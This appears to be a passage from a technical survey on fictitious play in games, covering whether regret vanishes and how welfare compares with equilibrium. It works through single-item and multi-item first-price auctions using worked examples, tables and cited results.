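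Kleinberg and colleagues proved that welfare approaches *M* + 1 from almost all starting points under the replicator dynamic, a continuous-time version of exponential weights. Discrete-time fictitious play also produces welfare of *M* + 1 in every round if the players don't all start with the same side. Only the player who matches can gain by switching, and the switch always leads to another combination worth *M* + 1. The runs again lengthen geometrically, so regret vanishes. Joint and independent beliefs lead to the same choices because each player's payoff depends on only one other player.

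Two players can also gain this way in larger games. *On the Approximation Performance of Fictitious Play in Finite Games* (2011) constructs a symmetric game in which both players take the same action in every round and eventually cycle through half of their actions. Each player then gets a payoff of 1 per round, about twice the payoff of a mixed equilibrium that uses the same actions.

### Average payoffs in continuous time

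Ostrovski and van Strien examined whether these games are exceptional among two-player games in continuous time. In that setting, average regret tends to exactly zero, so a player's average payoff approaches what the best response to the opponent's frequencies of play would earn.

This gives a simple way to compare fictitious play with a mixed equilibrium that uses all actions. Suppose the opponent's equilibrium frequencies minimize the payoff the player can get by best responding. Against any other frequencies, the player's best response then earns at least the equilibrium payoff, so in the long run the player does no worse than at equilibrium. The condition is strong, because opponents at equilibrium are not usually trying to minimize the player's payoff.

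It does hold in the following family of games, where β is between 0 and 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, −β | 0, 1 | β, 0 |
| Row 2 | β, 0 | 1, −β | 0, 1 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1 | β, 0 | 1, −β |

In the only equilibrium, both players use each action a third of the time. Row gets (1 + β)/3 and Column gets (1 − β)/3, so welfare is 2/3, while the optimum is 1. For each of Column's actions, Row's three possible payoffs add up to 1 + β, so their average equals Row's equilibrium payoff. Row's best action therefore earns at least that much, and more unless Column uses all three actions equally often. The same argument works for Column.

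Ostrovski and van Strien conclude that unless the players stay at the equilibrium, both eventually average more than their equilibrium payoffs, even in the games where play is chaotic. For at least one value of β, there is also a cycle on which both players earn more than their equilibrium payoffs at every moment. The equilibrium is the game's only correlated equilibrium, so no mediator could help them do as well by giving advice they would willingly follow.

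Players can also earn less under fictitious play than at equilibrium. Each player has a set of opponent frequencies against which even a best response earns no more than the equilibrium payoff. This set is a cone with its tip at the equilibrium. Both players are always worse off only if the cycle stays inside both cones, so it must stay on one side of the equilibrium instead of going around it.

Ostrovski and van Strien searched random three-by-three games for such a cycle and found one with eight steps. They adjusted the payoffs so that both players would get zero at equilibrium. Along the cycle, the players got about −0.5 and −0.25. Ostrovski and van Strien conjecture that games in which equilibrium is typically better for both players make up at most 1% of games with payoffs between 0 and 1.

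*Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2021) gives conditions under which average welfare under regularised learning rules is at least that of a Nash equilibrium. The results concern games in which each player's payoff depends on only one other player, as in the ring.

### The same play with different welfare

Ostrovski and van Strien had to adjust the payoffs in their eight-step example because the path of play doesn't determine whether the players do well. Two games are linearly equivalent if you can turn one into the other by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive constant and adding amounts that depend only on the opponent's action. The additions raise or lower the payoffs of all a player's actions equally, so best responses, equilibria and the path of fictitious play stay the same.

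The prisoner's dilemma is a simple example. Take 3 away from each player whenever the opponent cooperates.

| Row's action | Column's action | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| cooperate | defect | 0, 5 | 0, 2 |
| defect | cooperate | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| defect | defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is always better by 1 or 2 in both games, so players using fictitious play defect forever and get a total of 2. That total is a third of the optimum in the original game and equal to the optimum in the new one.

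Ostrovski and van Strien prove that every two-player game whose only equilibrium uses all actions is linearly equivalent to one that meets their condition for both players. In the new game, both players do better under continuous-time fictitious play than at equilibrium. For each player, the payoff from a best response is the highest of several linear functions of the opponent's frequencies, and these functions all have the same value at the equilibrium. Adding a suitable amount to the player's payoffs for each of the opponent's actions tilts all the functions together, so that the best-response payoff is lowest at the equilibrium. If a cycle goes around the equilibrium, however, no choice of amounts can keep both players below their equilibrium payoffs all the time.

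A change of this kind can also make Shapley's cycle inefficient. If each player receives an extra 10 whenever the other uses their first action, play follows the same runs as before, but the optimum becomes 20, at row 1 and column 1, which the cycle never visits. Average welfare is about 6.5 after 262 rounds and 12.0 after 1,732, and it keeps swinging between roughly these levels, compared with about 8.7 at the equilibrium. The cycle therefore yields between about 32% and 60% of the optimum, whereas the same actions yield 100% in the original game.

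As in two-strategy games, these additions leave each player's regret unchanged, but welfare also depends on how much each player gains or loses from what the others do. The smoothness inequality depends on these effects too, so it has to be checked again after any such addition.

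## First-price auctions for one item

When a seller repeatedly offers the same item to bidders whose values never change, regret under fictitious play vanishes and average welfare approaches the optimum, except that a tie between the top two bidders can reduce average welfare by up to half a bidding step. Hon-Snir, Monderer and Sela proved the main theorem, that the bids settle at an equilibrium, in *A Learning Approach to Auctions* (1996, journal version 1998), twenty years before the survey's question was posed.

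### The model and the theorem

Values and bids are whole numbers, and the lowest possible bid is 1. The cases below assume that every value is at least 2, so that everyone can bid below their value. If several bidders tie for the highest bid, each gets an equal share of the winner's payoff, which is what a lottery would give them on average. Bidders see all past bids but don't need to know each other's values. They may bid anything for a fixed number of opening rounds, then use fictitious play with joint beliefs.

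Joint beliefs are easy to maintain in an auction. A bidder needs to track only the highest competing bid in each round and how many rivals made it, because the payoff from a bid depends on nothing else about the rivals' bids.

Hon-Snir and colleagues assume two tie-breaking rules:

- A bidder whose last bid is still a best response repeats it (the keep-your-bid rule).
- Nobody ever bids their value or more (the below-value rule).

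The below-value rule never forces a bidder to choose a worse bid, because a bid one unit below the bidder's value earns at least zero and a bid at or above that value earns at most zero.

Under both rules, all bidders eventually stop changing their bids, and the final bids form a pure equilibrium of the one-round auction in which everyone knows all the values. The theorem also covers bidders who give recent rounds more weight and bidders who remember only a fixed number of rounds.

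### Why low bids disappear

Take two bidders who both value the item at 10, and compare a bid of 4 with a bid of 5.

- If the rival bids less than 4, both bids win, and the bid of 5 costs 1 more.
- If the rival bids exactly 4, a bid of 4 ties and earns (10 − 4)/2 = 3, while a bid of 5 wins outright and earns 5.
- If the rival bids 5 or more, a bid of 4 earns nothing, and a bid of 5 earns at least as much.

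So 4 can be a best response only if the rival has bid below 4 at least twice as often as exactly 4. In general, a bidder with value *v* who raises a bid from *k* to *k* + 1 loses 1 in each round where the highest competing bid was below *k*, and gains at least (*v* − *k* − 2)/2 in each round where it was exactly *k*. This gain is positive when *k* ≤ *v* − 3.

When two or more bidders share the highest value *v*, and *v* is at least 4, the proof eliminates their low bids one at a time.

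1. Nobody can bid below 1. If the highest competing bid has ever been 1, a bid of 2 is therefore better than a bid of 1. If it has never been 1, a bid of 1 would have earned nothing so far, while *v* − 1 would have earned something. Either way, the top bidders stop bidding 1.
2. From then on, the number of rounds with a highest competing bid of 1 stays fixed. If a top bidder kept returning to a bid of 2, that bid would have to keep up with 3, so the number of rounds with a highest competing bid of exactly 2 would also have to stay below some limit. The total that a bid of 2 could have earned would then be limited too, while *v* − 1 earns something in every round and must eventually overtake it. So the top bidders stop bidding 2.
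3. The same reasoning removes 3, then 4, and so on up to *v* − 3.

If only one bidder has the highest value, the elimination stops at the second-highest value instead. The top bidder never needs to bid more than that, because all rivals bid below it.

Two bidders with a value of 10 who both start at 1 move up as follows.

| Both bid | In rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4–5 |
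| 5 | 6–9 |
| 6 | 10–19 |
| 7 | 20–58 |
| 8 | 59 onwards |

The two bidders never bid 9, because a tie at 8 earns each of them (10 − 8)/2 = 1, and winning outright at 9 also earns 1. Each bidder's total regret reaches 9.5 by round 59 and then stops growing, so average regret is below 0.01 after 1,000 rounds. If a third bidder with a value of 10 joins them, a tie at 8 earns each bidder only 2/3, so all three raise their bids to 9 in round 110.

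With finer bidding steps, the bids take much longer to settle. If the item is worth 1,000 steps (say, 10 dollars with bids in whole cents), two bidders who start at the lowest bid need about a hundred million rounds. But average regret becomes small long before that. Each move from *k* to *k* + 1 adds at most (*v* − *k* − 2)/2 to a bidder's total regret, so the total never exceeds about 250,000 steps. After a million rounds, average regret is at most a quarter of a cent.

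Hon-Snir and colleagues also considered a shorter proof, but it fails for auctions. Monderer and Sela had shown that under the keep-your-bid rule, a fictitious player changes action only if the new action would have earned more in the last round, so play must settle in any game where such changes can't form a cycle. Auctions allow these cycles. If two bidders value the item at 7, for example, the bids can go from (5, 2) to (2, 5) to (6, 2) and back to (5, 2), and each change is an improvement against the rival's previous bid. A proof for auctions therefore has to use the specific way payoffs depend on bids.

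### Where the bids settle

The final bids depend on how many bidders have the highest value and how far it exceeds the other bidders' values. In the table, *v*₁ is the highest value and *v*₂ is the highest value among the other bidders.

| Bidders with the highest value | Final bids | Payoff of each top bidder | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, ahead by 2 or more, or ahead by 1 of several bidders who share *v*₂ | top bidder *v*₂, at least one bidder with value *v*₂ at *v*₂ − 1 | *v*₁ − *v*₂ | optimal |
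| One, ahead by 1 of a single bidder with value *v*₂ | the same, or both at *v*₂ − 1 | 1 | optimal, or *v*₁ − 1/2 if they tie |
| Two | both at *v*₁ − 1, or both at *v*₁ − 2 if *v*₂ is below *v*₁ − 1 | 1/2 or 1 | optimal |
| Three or more (*m* bidders) | all at *v*₁ − 1 | 1/*m* | optimal |

All other bidders keep bidding below their own values and lose. Each bidder switches bids only finitely often, so by the switching bound, total regret stays below a constant and average regret shrinks like 1/*T*.

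Welfare can stay below the optimum only in the second row. Suppose the values are 10 and 9, and both bidders start at 8. The bidder with value 10 earns (10 − 8)/2 = 1 from the tie and would also earn 1 by bidding 9, so under the keep-your-bid rule they stay at 8. The other bidder earns 1/2 and can't do better. They tie forever, and average welfare is 9.5 instead of 10. Neither bidder has regret in the long run, so the loss comes only from the size of the bidding step. If bids are in cents, the loss is half a cent. The smallest values that allow this kind of tie are 3 and 2, where welfare is 83% of the optimum, compared with the general guarantee of 63%.

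With two top bidders, the two possible outcomes differ only in how the bidders and the seller split the gains. If both bidders value the item at 10, a price of 8 gives each bidder 1 a round, while a price of 9 gives each bidder 1/2 and the seller 1 more. Welfare is 10 in both cases.

### Losing bids that never settle

Without the keep-your-bid rule, the bids may keep changing. In Hon-Snir and colleagues' example, two bidders value the item at 9 and 5, and their bids repeat the pattern

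(5, 4), (5, 4), (5, 1).

The second bidder loses every round, and every bid below 5 is equally good for them, so they can switch between 4 and 1, bidding 4 in two thirds of the rounds. The first bidder earns 9 − 5 = 4 a round by bidding 5. A fixed bid of 4 would have tied when the second bidder bid 4 and won otherwise, for an average of 5 × (1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 3.33. A fixed bid of 2 would have averaged 7/3. So 5 remains the first bidder's best response, even though (5, 1) is not an equilibrium.

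Beliefs here converge to a mixed equilibrium in which the first bidder always bids 5, and the second bids 4 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. The second bidder could also choose freely between 1 and 2 in every third round, and then the frequencies might never converge to a single point. Hon-Snir and colleagues prove that with two bidders and only the below-value rule, the frequencies always approach the set of equilibria.

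With three bidders, even this can fail. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, give an example in which the values are 10, 7 and 7 and the bids repeat the pattern

(7, 6, 1), (7, 1, 6), (7, 1, 1).

In every third round, bidder 1 pays 7 when 2 would have been enough, so the bids in those rounds aren't an equilibrium. Each bidder's bid frequencies don't approach an equilibrium either. But bidder 1 has no regret, because even the best alternatives wouldn't have given a higher average payoff.

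| Bidder 1's fixed bid | Result over three rounds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | three wins | 3 |
| 6 | one win, two ties | (4 + 2 + 2)/3 ≈ 2.67 |
| 2 | one win | 8/3 ≈ 2.67 |

Bidders 2 and 3 earn nothing, but no bid below 7 would have won, and a bid of 7 would at best have tied and earned zero. So every bidder's regret is zero. Bidder 1 wins every round, so welfare is always 10, the optimum.

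An opponent could exploit the algorithm in Deng and colleagues' example, so, as they remark, it is not a no-regret algorithm. But this sequence of bids has no regret. Bidder 1 could gain only by bidding 2 in the right rounds, which would require knowing the rivals' next bids.

Hon-Snir and colleagues' proof implies that regret vanishes in the same way whenever everyone bids below their value, because the proof eliminates low bids without using the keep-your-bid rule.

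- If one bidder leads by at least 2, or by 1 over several bidders who share *v*₂, that bidder eventually bids *v*₂ in every round. Everyone else then loses, whichever bids they choose.
- If several bidders share the highest value *v*, they all eventually repeat the same bid, *v* − 1 or *v* − 2.
- If one bidder leads a single rival by 1, that bidder may keep switching between *v*₂ − 1 and *v*₂, but only if the rival always bids *v*₂ − 1. Both bids then earn exactly 1.

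In each case, every bidder's total regret eventually stops growing. With one item, fixed values and joint beliefs, average regret therefore vanishes, and average welfare comes within half a bidding step of the optimum. Both results hold even if beliefs don't converge and the bids are not an equilibrium in every round.

Hon-Snir and colleagues conjecture that their theorems also hold without the below-value rule, but they give no proof because it would be much longer.

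### Independent beliefs

Bidder 1 in Deng and colleagues' example would act differently if it believed that the other two bidders bid independently. After each full cycle, bidders 2 and 3 have each bid 1 in two thirds of the rounds. Multiplying these frequencies gives a probability of 4/9 that both bid 1 in the same round, although they have done so in only a third of the rounds. A bid of 2 then appears to be worth (10 − 2) × 4/9 = 32/9, or about 3.56, compared with 3 for a bid of 7.

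Bidder 1 would therefore bid 2 in round 4. If bidder 2 bids 6 as before, bidder 2 wins, and welfare in that round falls from 10 to 7. If the rivals repeated their pattern forever, bidder 1 would keep bidding 2, win only every third round and average a payoff of 8/3, with a regret of 1/3. But the rivals also respond to past bids, and once bidder 1 has bid 2, they can win at low prices too. This breaks the cycle, and no theorem describes what follows. Hon-Snir and colleagues write that they don't know whether any of their convergence results hold for independent beliefs with three or more bidders.

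Their working paper has a similar example with four bidders, whose values are 9, 5, 5 and 5. The first always bids 5. The other three take turns bidding 4, and each bids 1 when it is not their turn. Contrary to what Hon-Snir and colleagues say, 5 is the first bidder's best response to the others' separate bid frequencies. It earns 4, while a bid of 4 appears to earn about 3.0 and a bid of 2 about 2.1. Deng and colleagues' example does show the effect.

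### Rules that mostly follow the leader

Deng and colleagues study a wider family of learning rules, which they call mean-based. A rule is mean-based if, for some sequence γₜ that falls to zero, it chooses a bid in round *t* with probability at most γₜ whenever that bid's average past payoff trails another bid's by more than *V*γₜ, where *V* is an upper limit on the bidders' values. Fictitious play with joint beliefs, which Deng and colleagues list as "follow the leader", satisfies this with γₜ = 0. Exponential weights is also mean-based if its parameter shrinks suitably over time. So is a rule that usually follows the leader but bids at random with a small, shrinking probability.

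As before, values are fixed and every bidder bids below their value, but bids of zero are now allowed. Deng and colleagues prove the following results for bidders who all use mean-based rules. The highest value is denoted *v*.

- If three or more bidders have value *v*, then with probability 1 the share of rounds in which they all bid *v* − 1 tends to one. Each top bidder's probability of bidding *v* − 1 also tends to one.
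- If exactly two bidders have value *v*, then with probability 1 either the share of rounds in which both bid *v* − 1 tends to one, or the share in which both bid *v* − 2 does. Only *v* − 1 is possible if a third bidder has value *v* − 1.

Regret vanishes in both cases because each bidder's average payoff approaches the equilibrium payoff, and the average payoff of every fixed bid approaches what that bid would earn against the equilibrium bids. Welfare tends to the optimum because a bidder with the highest value wins in almost all rounds. For fictitious play, the elimination argument also shows that the top bidders eventually stop changing their bids. Randomising bidders can always make an occasional low bid, so Deng and colleagues need a probabilistic version of the argument. They divide time into ever longer periods and show that the low bids become rare one after another. Their bound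 on the time this takes grows exponentially with the highest value, but their simulations converged much faster.

The simulations also show that the learning rule can affect the price. Deng and colleagues simulated two bidders who each valued the item at 4, running 2,000 rounds a thousand times for each rule. When the bidders occasionally bid at random, they settled on 2 in 868 runs and on 3 in the other 132. When they used exponential weights, they settled on 3 every time.

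With a single top bidder, randomising can keep the bids from settling. Deng and colleagues simulated 20,000 rounds with two bidders who valued the item at 8 and 6. When the top bidder usually bids 6 but occasionally bids at random, the other bidder does best by bidding 3 and hoping for a low random bid. The top bidder then lowers their usual bid to 5, the other bidder raises theirs to 5 to tie, the top bidder returns to 6, and the cycle repeats. Still, the share of rounds in which the top bidder bid 6 seemed to approach one. If it does, the share of rounds in which the item goes to the wrong bidder approaches zero.

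### Values that change every round

In many auctions, a bidder's value for the item changes from round to round. An advertiser, for example, may value one visitor to a website more than the next. A bidder then needs a bid for each possible value, and the natural requirement is that regret vanishes separately for each value.

*No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) treats each combination of a bidder and a value as a separate player, and the players who take part in each round are drawn at random. It proves that if the bidders' values are independent and every such player's regret vanishes, average welfare meets the smoothness guarantee with probability 1. For first-price auctions, that guarantee is again 63% of the average optimum.

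In a first-price auction of one item, the argument gives the 63% guarantee for any sequence of values, including correlated ones. The random alternative bid behind the guarantee depends only on the bidder's own value, so the smoothness inequality holds in each round whatever the values are, and can be summed over rounds.

It remains to show that regret vanishes for each value under fictitious play, and few results address this. Hon-Snir and colleagues describe a study by Hon-Snir of bidders whose values are drawn independently and uniformly from the numbers 1 to *V*. They report that if *V* is at most seven, play eventually matches an equilibrium with probability 1, and that computer simulations suggested the same for larger *V*.

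The tie-breaking rule can determine whether beliefs converge. Heymann (2026), in *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, studies continuous-time fictitious play between two bidders whose strategies are always identical. Each has a value of 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, the possible bids are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and each bidder wins a tie half the time. A bidder with value 0 always bids 0, so the best bid for a bidder with value 1 depends on what the rival bids when the rival's value is also 1.

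| Rival's bid at value 1 | Payoff from 0.1 | Payoff from 0.2 | Payoff from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The best reply to each bid is a slightly higher one, until it becomes better to drop back to 0.1 and win mainly against rivals with value 0. In the only symmetric equilibrium, a bidder with value 1 uses the three positive bids with probabilities 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13. Heymann proves that this equilibrium is unstable and that nearby play moves away from it towards a stable cycle. A simulation in separate rounds approached the same cycle.

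The cycle doesn't reduce welfare. A bidder with value 1 always bids at least 0.1 in the long run, so a bidder with value 0 wins only when both values are 0. Regret also vanishes, as it does in continuous time in general. It would also vanish if play followed the cycle in discrete rounds, because each trip around the cycle involves only three switches and multiplies the total number of rounds played by about six.

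Beliefs do converge if a tie gives both bidders a payoff of zero. Heymann proves this for two bidders whose values are independent and have the same distribution, provided that both always bid below their values. The proof first shows that the bid for the lowest value settles just below that value, then works upwards one value at a time. Heymann concedes that this treatment of ties is hard to justify as an auction rule and recommends it as a way to compute equilibria. In the original auction, a bidder could gain at most half the highest value times the probability of the most common bid by deviating from the resulting strategies. If the highest value is 1 and no bid has a probability above 1%, the gain is at most 0.005.

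### Numerical studies with correlated values

In *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria*, Heymann and Mertikopoulos (2025) tested numerically whether fictitious play converges when the bidders' values are correlated, a case no theorem covers. Like Hartline and colleagues, they treat each combination of a bidder and a value as a separate player. In each step, every player chooses a best response to the others' average strategies, and in most of the experiments these averages weight all steps equally. They give tied bidders a payoff of zero because this seemed to improve convergence.

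The experiments measure the result by ε, the most any player could gain by deviating from the final average strategies. They included the following auctions.

- Two bidders independently have a value of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The exact equilibrium for continuous bids is known, and the computed strategies came close to it only when ties paid nothing. They did not when tied bidders shared the item or when each received one.
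- A hidden coin toss determines whether two bidders draw their values from the range 0 to 2/3 or from the range 1/3 to 1. This makes the values correlated, and ε was 0.000012.
- In 20 randomly generated auctions with correlated values, ε was small throughout.
- In four auctions with four or five bidder-value combinations, plots showed that the players used bids with roughly the highest available payoff.

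An earlier version of the study, *A heuristic for estimating Nash equilibria in first-price auctions with correlated values*, gives more detail on random auctions. Heymann and Mertikopoulos drew ten values between 0 and 1, then chose 20 random pairs of them to set against each other, with bids in increments of 0.01. In ten such auctions, ε ranged from 0.0005 to 0.014 after a million iterations. At 0.014, a player could still gain more than one bid increment by changing strategy.

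Heymann and Mertikopoulos stress that they don't claim convergence in all first-price auctions. A small ε also doesn't imply small regret. In the drivers' game, for example, ε would tend to zero while both drivers earned nothing.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) measures welfare only at the approximate equilibria that fictitious play produces. The bidders are 110 language models competing to answer users' prompts. A model's value for a prompt is its estimated chance of answering correctly minus its cost. Values are correlated across models because some prompts are hard for all of them. Each bid can depend on the model's own value and on which of 20 groups the prompt belongs to.

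Welfare was 99.2% of the optimum. Trivedi and colleagues then searched for a bad outcome. They considered only bids that kept at least 95% of a model's best possible payoff, and had each model choose the one that reduced welfare most. Welfare was still 98.8% overall and 93% in the worst group of prompts. Losses were larger when one strong model faced little competition. In a market with one strong general model and three weaker or specialised ones, the loss under the same search was 5.1%. Replacing one of the weaker models with a second strong one reduced it to 0.8%.

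## Auctions for several items

No paper since 2016 appears to have answered the survey's question for auctions of several items. Recent work by Heymann and by Heymann and Mertikopoulos concerns auctions of a single item. But a small example shows that the answer is no for smooth auctions in general. With three bidders and three items, fictitious play can yield a third of the optimal welfare forever, whereas smoothness would guarantee half if the bidders had no regret.

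### Bidders who move together

Suppose there are *n* items and *n* bidders. Each bidder wants one item and values any of them at 1. In each round, a bidder picks one item and bids either 0 or 1/2 on it. Each item has its own first-price auction, a lottery decides ties, and an item without bids goes unsold. The optimal welfare is *n*, which the bidders reach if they all pick different items. Roughgarden and colleagues trace auctions of this kind to a 1979 paper by Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Weber, whose bidders could also bid on only one item.

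The half-value bid from the single-item auction shows that this auction is smooth too. Each bidder is assigned a different item, and their alternative bid is 1/2 on that item. As before, the payoff from this bid is at least 1/2 minus the item's current price. These payoffs add up to at least *n*/2 minus the revenue, so the auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth. Vanishing regret would therefore guarantee average welfare of at least half the optimum in the limit.

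Now all bidders use fictitious play without starting weights. They all begin by bidding 0 on item 1, and they choose the lowest-numbered item when several are equally good. The table shows play with three bidders. Its middle columns show what a fixed bid would have earned so far, counting a three-way tie as 1/3.

| Round | 0 on item 1 | 0 on item 2 | 0 on item 3 | 1/2 on any item | Everyone bids 0 on |
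|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | item 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | item 2 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 2 | 1 | item 3 |
| 4 | 7/3 | 7/3 | 7/3 | 3/2 | item 1 |
| 5 | 8/3 | 10/3 | 10/3 | 2 | item 2 |

Every bidder sees that the others have neglected an item and moves to it, so they all bid on the same item. In each round, one bidder wins that item for free and the other two items go unsold.

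The same thing happens for any *n*. If the rivals have used an item in *c* of the first *t* rounds, a bid of 0 on it would have earned *t* − *c* + *c*/*n*, so a bid of 0 does best on the least used item. The rivals have used that item in at most 1/*n* of the rounds, so a bid of 0 on it would have averaged at least 1 − 1/*n* + 1/*n*², which is never below 3/4, while a bid of 1/2 would have averaged only 1/2.

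Independent beliefs lead to the same choices. If each rival has picked an item with frequency *q* > 0, a bidder with independent beliefs expects a bid of 0 on it to earn

[1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ] / (*nq*).

This falls as *q* rises, so the least used item is again the best. Its frequency is at most 1/*n*, so the formula gives at least 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which is always above 63%. Bidding 0 therefore still looks better than bidding 1/2.

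Each bidder earns 1/*n* per round on average, while a fixed bid of 0 on one item would have averaged 1 − 1/*n* + 1/*n*² after every full rotation. Average regret therefore tends to

1 − 2/*n* + 1/*n*² = (1 − 1/*n*)².

| Bidders and items | Share of optimal welfare | Average regret of each bidder | Share of optimal welfare at the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.44 | 70% |
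| 5 | 20% | 0.64 | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 | 65% |

With two bidders, welfare equals the guarantee even though regret persists, but with three or more, welfare is below the guarantee. This is consistent with the smoothness bound. With three bidders, each has a regret of 4/9, so their total regret is 4/3, which reduces the guaranteed welfare from 3/2 to 1/6.

The last column refers to the equilibrium in which every bidder bids 0 on an item drawn at random. The bidders' beliefs converge to this equilibrium because each of them bids on every item equally often. As with the two drivers, each bidder's frequencies match the equilibrium, but the combinations of choices across bidders do not.

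So fictitious play does not always have vanishing regret in smooth auctions, and no fixed share of the optimal welfare is guaranteed, because 1/*n* can be arbitrarily small. In the single-item auction, bidders who keep tying at a low price eventually raise their bids. Here, trying to get another item for free looks better to them than raising their bids.

### How much of a coincidence this is

The example uses identical bidders, identical starts and only two possible bids, so it is worth checking which of these it needs.

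The short list of bids simplifies the arithmetic, but the result doesn't depend on it. Suppose bids can be any multiple of 0.1. By round 4, a bid of 0.1 would have earned 2.7, compared with 7/3 for a bid of 0, so the bidders start to raise their bids. But whatever the list of bids, identical bidders with identical records and the same tie-breaking rule always make the same choice, so they still all bid on the same item and welfare is 1 in every round.

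Regret also persists. No one bids on the least used item in at least a fraction 1 − 1/*n* of the rounds, so a bidder who always bid 0 on it would have earned an average of at least 1 − 1/*n* per round. Each bidder earns at most 1/*n* on average, so average regret is at least 1 − 2/*n*, or 1/3 with three bidders. A finer list of bids widens the gap between welfare and the guarantee, because the guarantee rises towards 63%.

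Ties matter more in this example, since the bidders face one in most rounds. If each of three bidders tossed a coin between items 2 and 3 in round 2, all three would choose the same item only one time in four. But ties are easy to remove, for example by having everyone value item 1 at 1, item 2 at 1 + √2/100 and item 3 at 1 + √3/100. The ratios between these values are irrational, so after the first round a bid of 0 is never equally good on two items. The three bidders still agree on which item is best, so they still all choose the same one. In the long run they spend about 32%, 34% and 34% of the rounds on the three items, and welfare remains a third of the optimum.

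The bidders don't need identical starting beliefs either. Suppose each bidder starts with a total weight of 1, spread across three possibilities: both rivals bid 0 on item 1, both bid 0 on item 2, or both bid 0 on item 3.

| Bidder | Both on item 1 | Both on item 2 | Both on item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Each bidder bids on the item with the lowest weight, so all three start on item 1. Each round adds 1 to the weight of the item they bid on, so they move to item 2 and then to item 3. After three rounds every weight has risen by 1 and the order is the same as at the start. There is never a tie, and small changes to the weights make no difference, because the example only needs the bidders to rank the items in the same order.

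Such agreement is less likely with more bidders. If the rankings are random and independent, three bidders agree one time in 36, but five bidders ranking five items agree only about once in 200 million. However, a smaller group of bidders can still keep choosing the same items as each other. Suppose A and B start on item 1 and C starts on item 2, without starting weights. C keeps item 2 forever, while A and B keep switching together between items 1 and 3. Welfare is then two thirds of the optimum, which is above the guarantee, although A and B each have an average regret of 1/4. If all three start on different items, they stay there and welfare is optimal.

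Differences between the bidders' values matter only if they change how a bidder compares the items. If A values every item at 1, B at 1.1 and C at 1.2, the rotation continues, because each bidder still ranks the zero bids in the same way and still prefers them to a bid of 1/2. But suppose all values are 1 except A's value for item 1, which is 1.001. Each full rotation then improves item 1 slightly relative to the others in A's record. In round 860, A stays on item 1 while B and C move on. From then on B and C alternate between items 2 and 3, and welfare is about two thirds of the optimum. All three bidders therefore fail permanently only if they agree exactly on the relative values of the items. Real bidders rarely would, but near agreement can still prolong the failure for hundreds of rounds.

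Bidders would avoid this failure if they took turns, as in Brown's original version of fictitious play. The second bidder would see the first bidder's bid on item 1 and choose item 2, and the third would choose item 3.

### Bidding on every item

The restriction to one bid per round is harder to remove. The example no longer works when bidders can bid on every item at once, as they can in the simultaneous auctions that the survey mainly discusses.

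Suppose the three bidders may bid 0 or 1/2 on as many items as they like, and that they all bid 0 on everything. Each item goes to a randomly chosen bidder. A bidder fails to win any item with probability (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, so expected welfare is

*n*·[1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ].

With three bidders, average welfare is 19/9 out of 3, or about 70% of the optimum, and it stays above 63% for every *n*. The bidders have no regret. Each earns 19/27 ≈ 0.70 a round on average, while bidding 1/2 to guarantee an item would earn only 0.5.

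The bidders reach this outcome even from a bad start. Suppose they all begin by bidding 0 on item 1 alone and break ties by choosing the fewest items.

| Round | Items on which everyone bids 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 |
| 5 | 1 and 3 |
| 6 | 2 and 3 |
| 7 onwards | 1, 2 and 3 |

By round 4, the record shows that a bidder needs two bids to get a free item every time. By round 7, two are no longer enough. Extra bids of 0 cost nothing, so the bidders end up bidding on every item. The lottery then decides who gets each one, which separates the bidders when their own choices couldn't.

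The coarse list of bids matters here. If a bid of 0.1 were possible, it would win an item for certain and earn 0.9, so bidding 0 on everything would not be an equilibrium. Roughgarden and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Bikhchandani that pure equilibria of simultaneous first-price auctions are fully efficient. With more bids to choose from, identical bidders would start bidding above 0, and no theorem establishes where they would end up or whether their regret would vanish. But expected welfare would still be 70% as long as identical bidders all placed some bid on every item, because each item would still go to a random bidder.

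This covers only identical bidders who make the same choices. It is still open whether fictitious play can fall below the guarantee in ordinary simultaneous auctions, where bidders differ and bids are unrestricted.

### One bidder at a time

Many results on adaptive bidding concern a simpler process, in which bidders update one at a time and respond to the current bids instead of the whole record. In the example with one bid each, suppose all three bidders start by bidding on item 1. The first to update moves to item 2, the next moves to item 3, and the last is the only bidder left on item 1. Because they take turns, the bidders can't all move to the same free item at once.

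Dütting and Kesselheim (2016), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding*, prove welfare bounds for best-response dynamics when the seller uses a separate second-price auction for each item. The bidders update their bids in a fixed rotation. If their valuations are complement-free, welfare is at least a third of the optimum from the time everyone has updated once. This bound holds even if the bids never converge. One version of the process always converges for such valuations, but it can take exponentially many steps.

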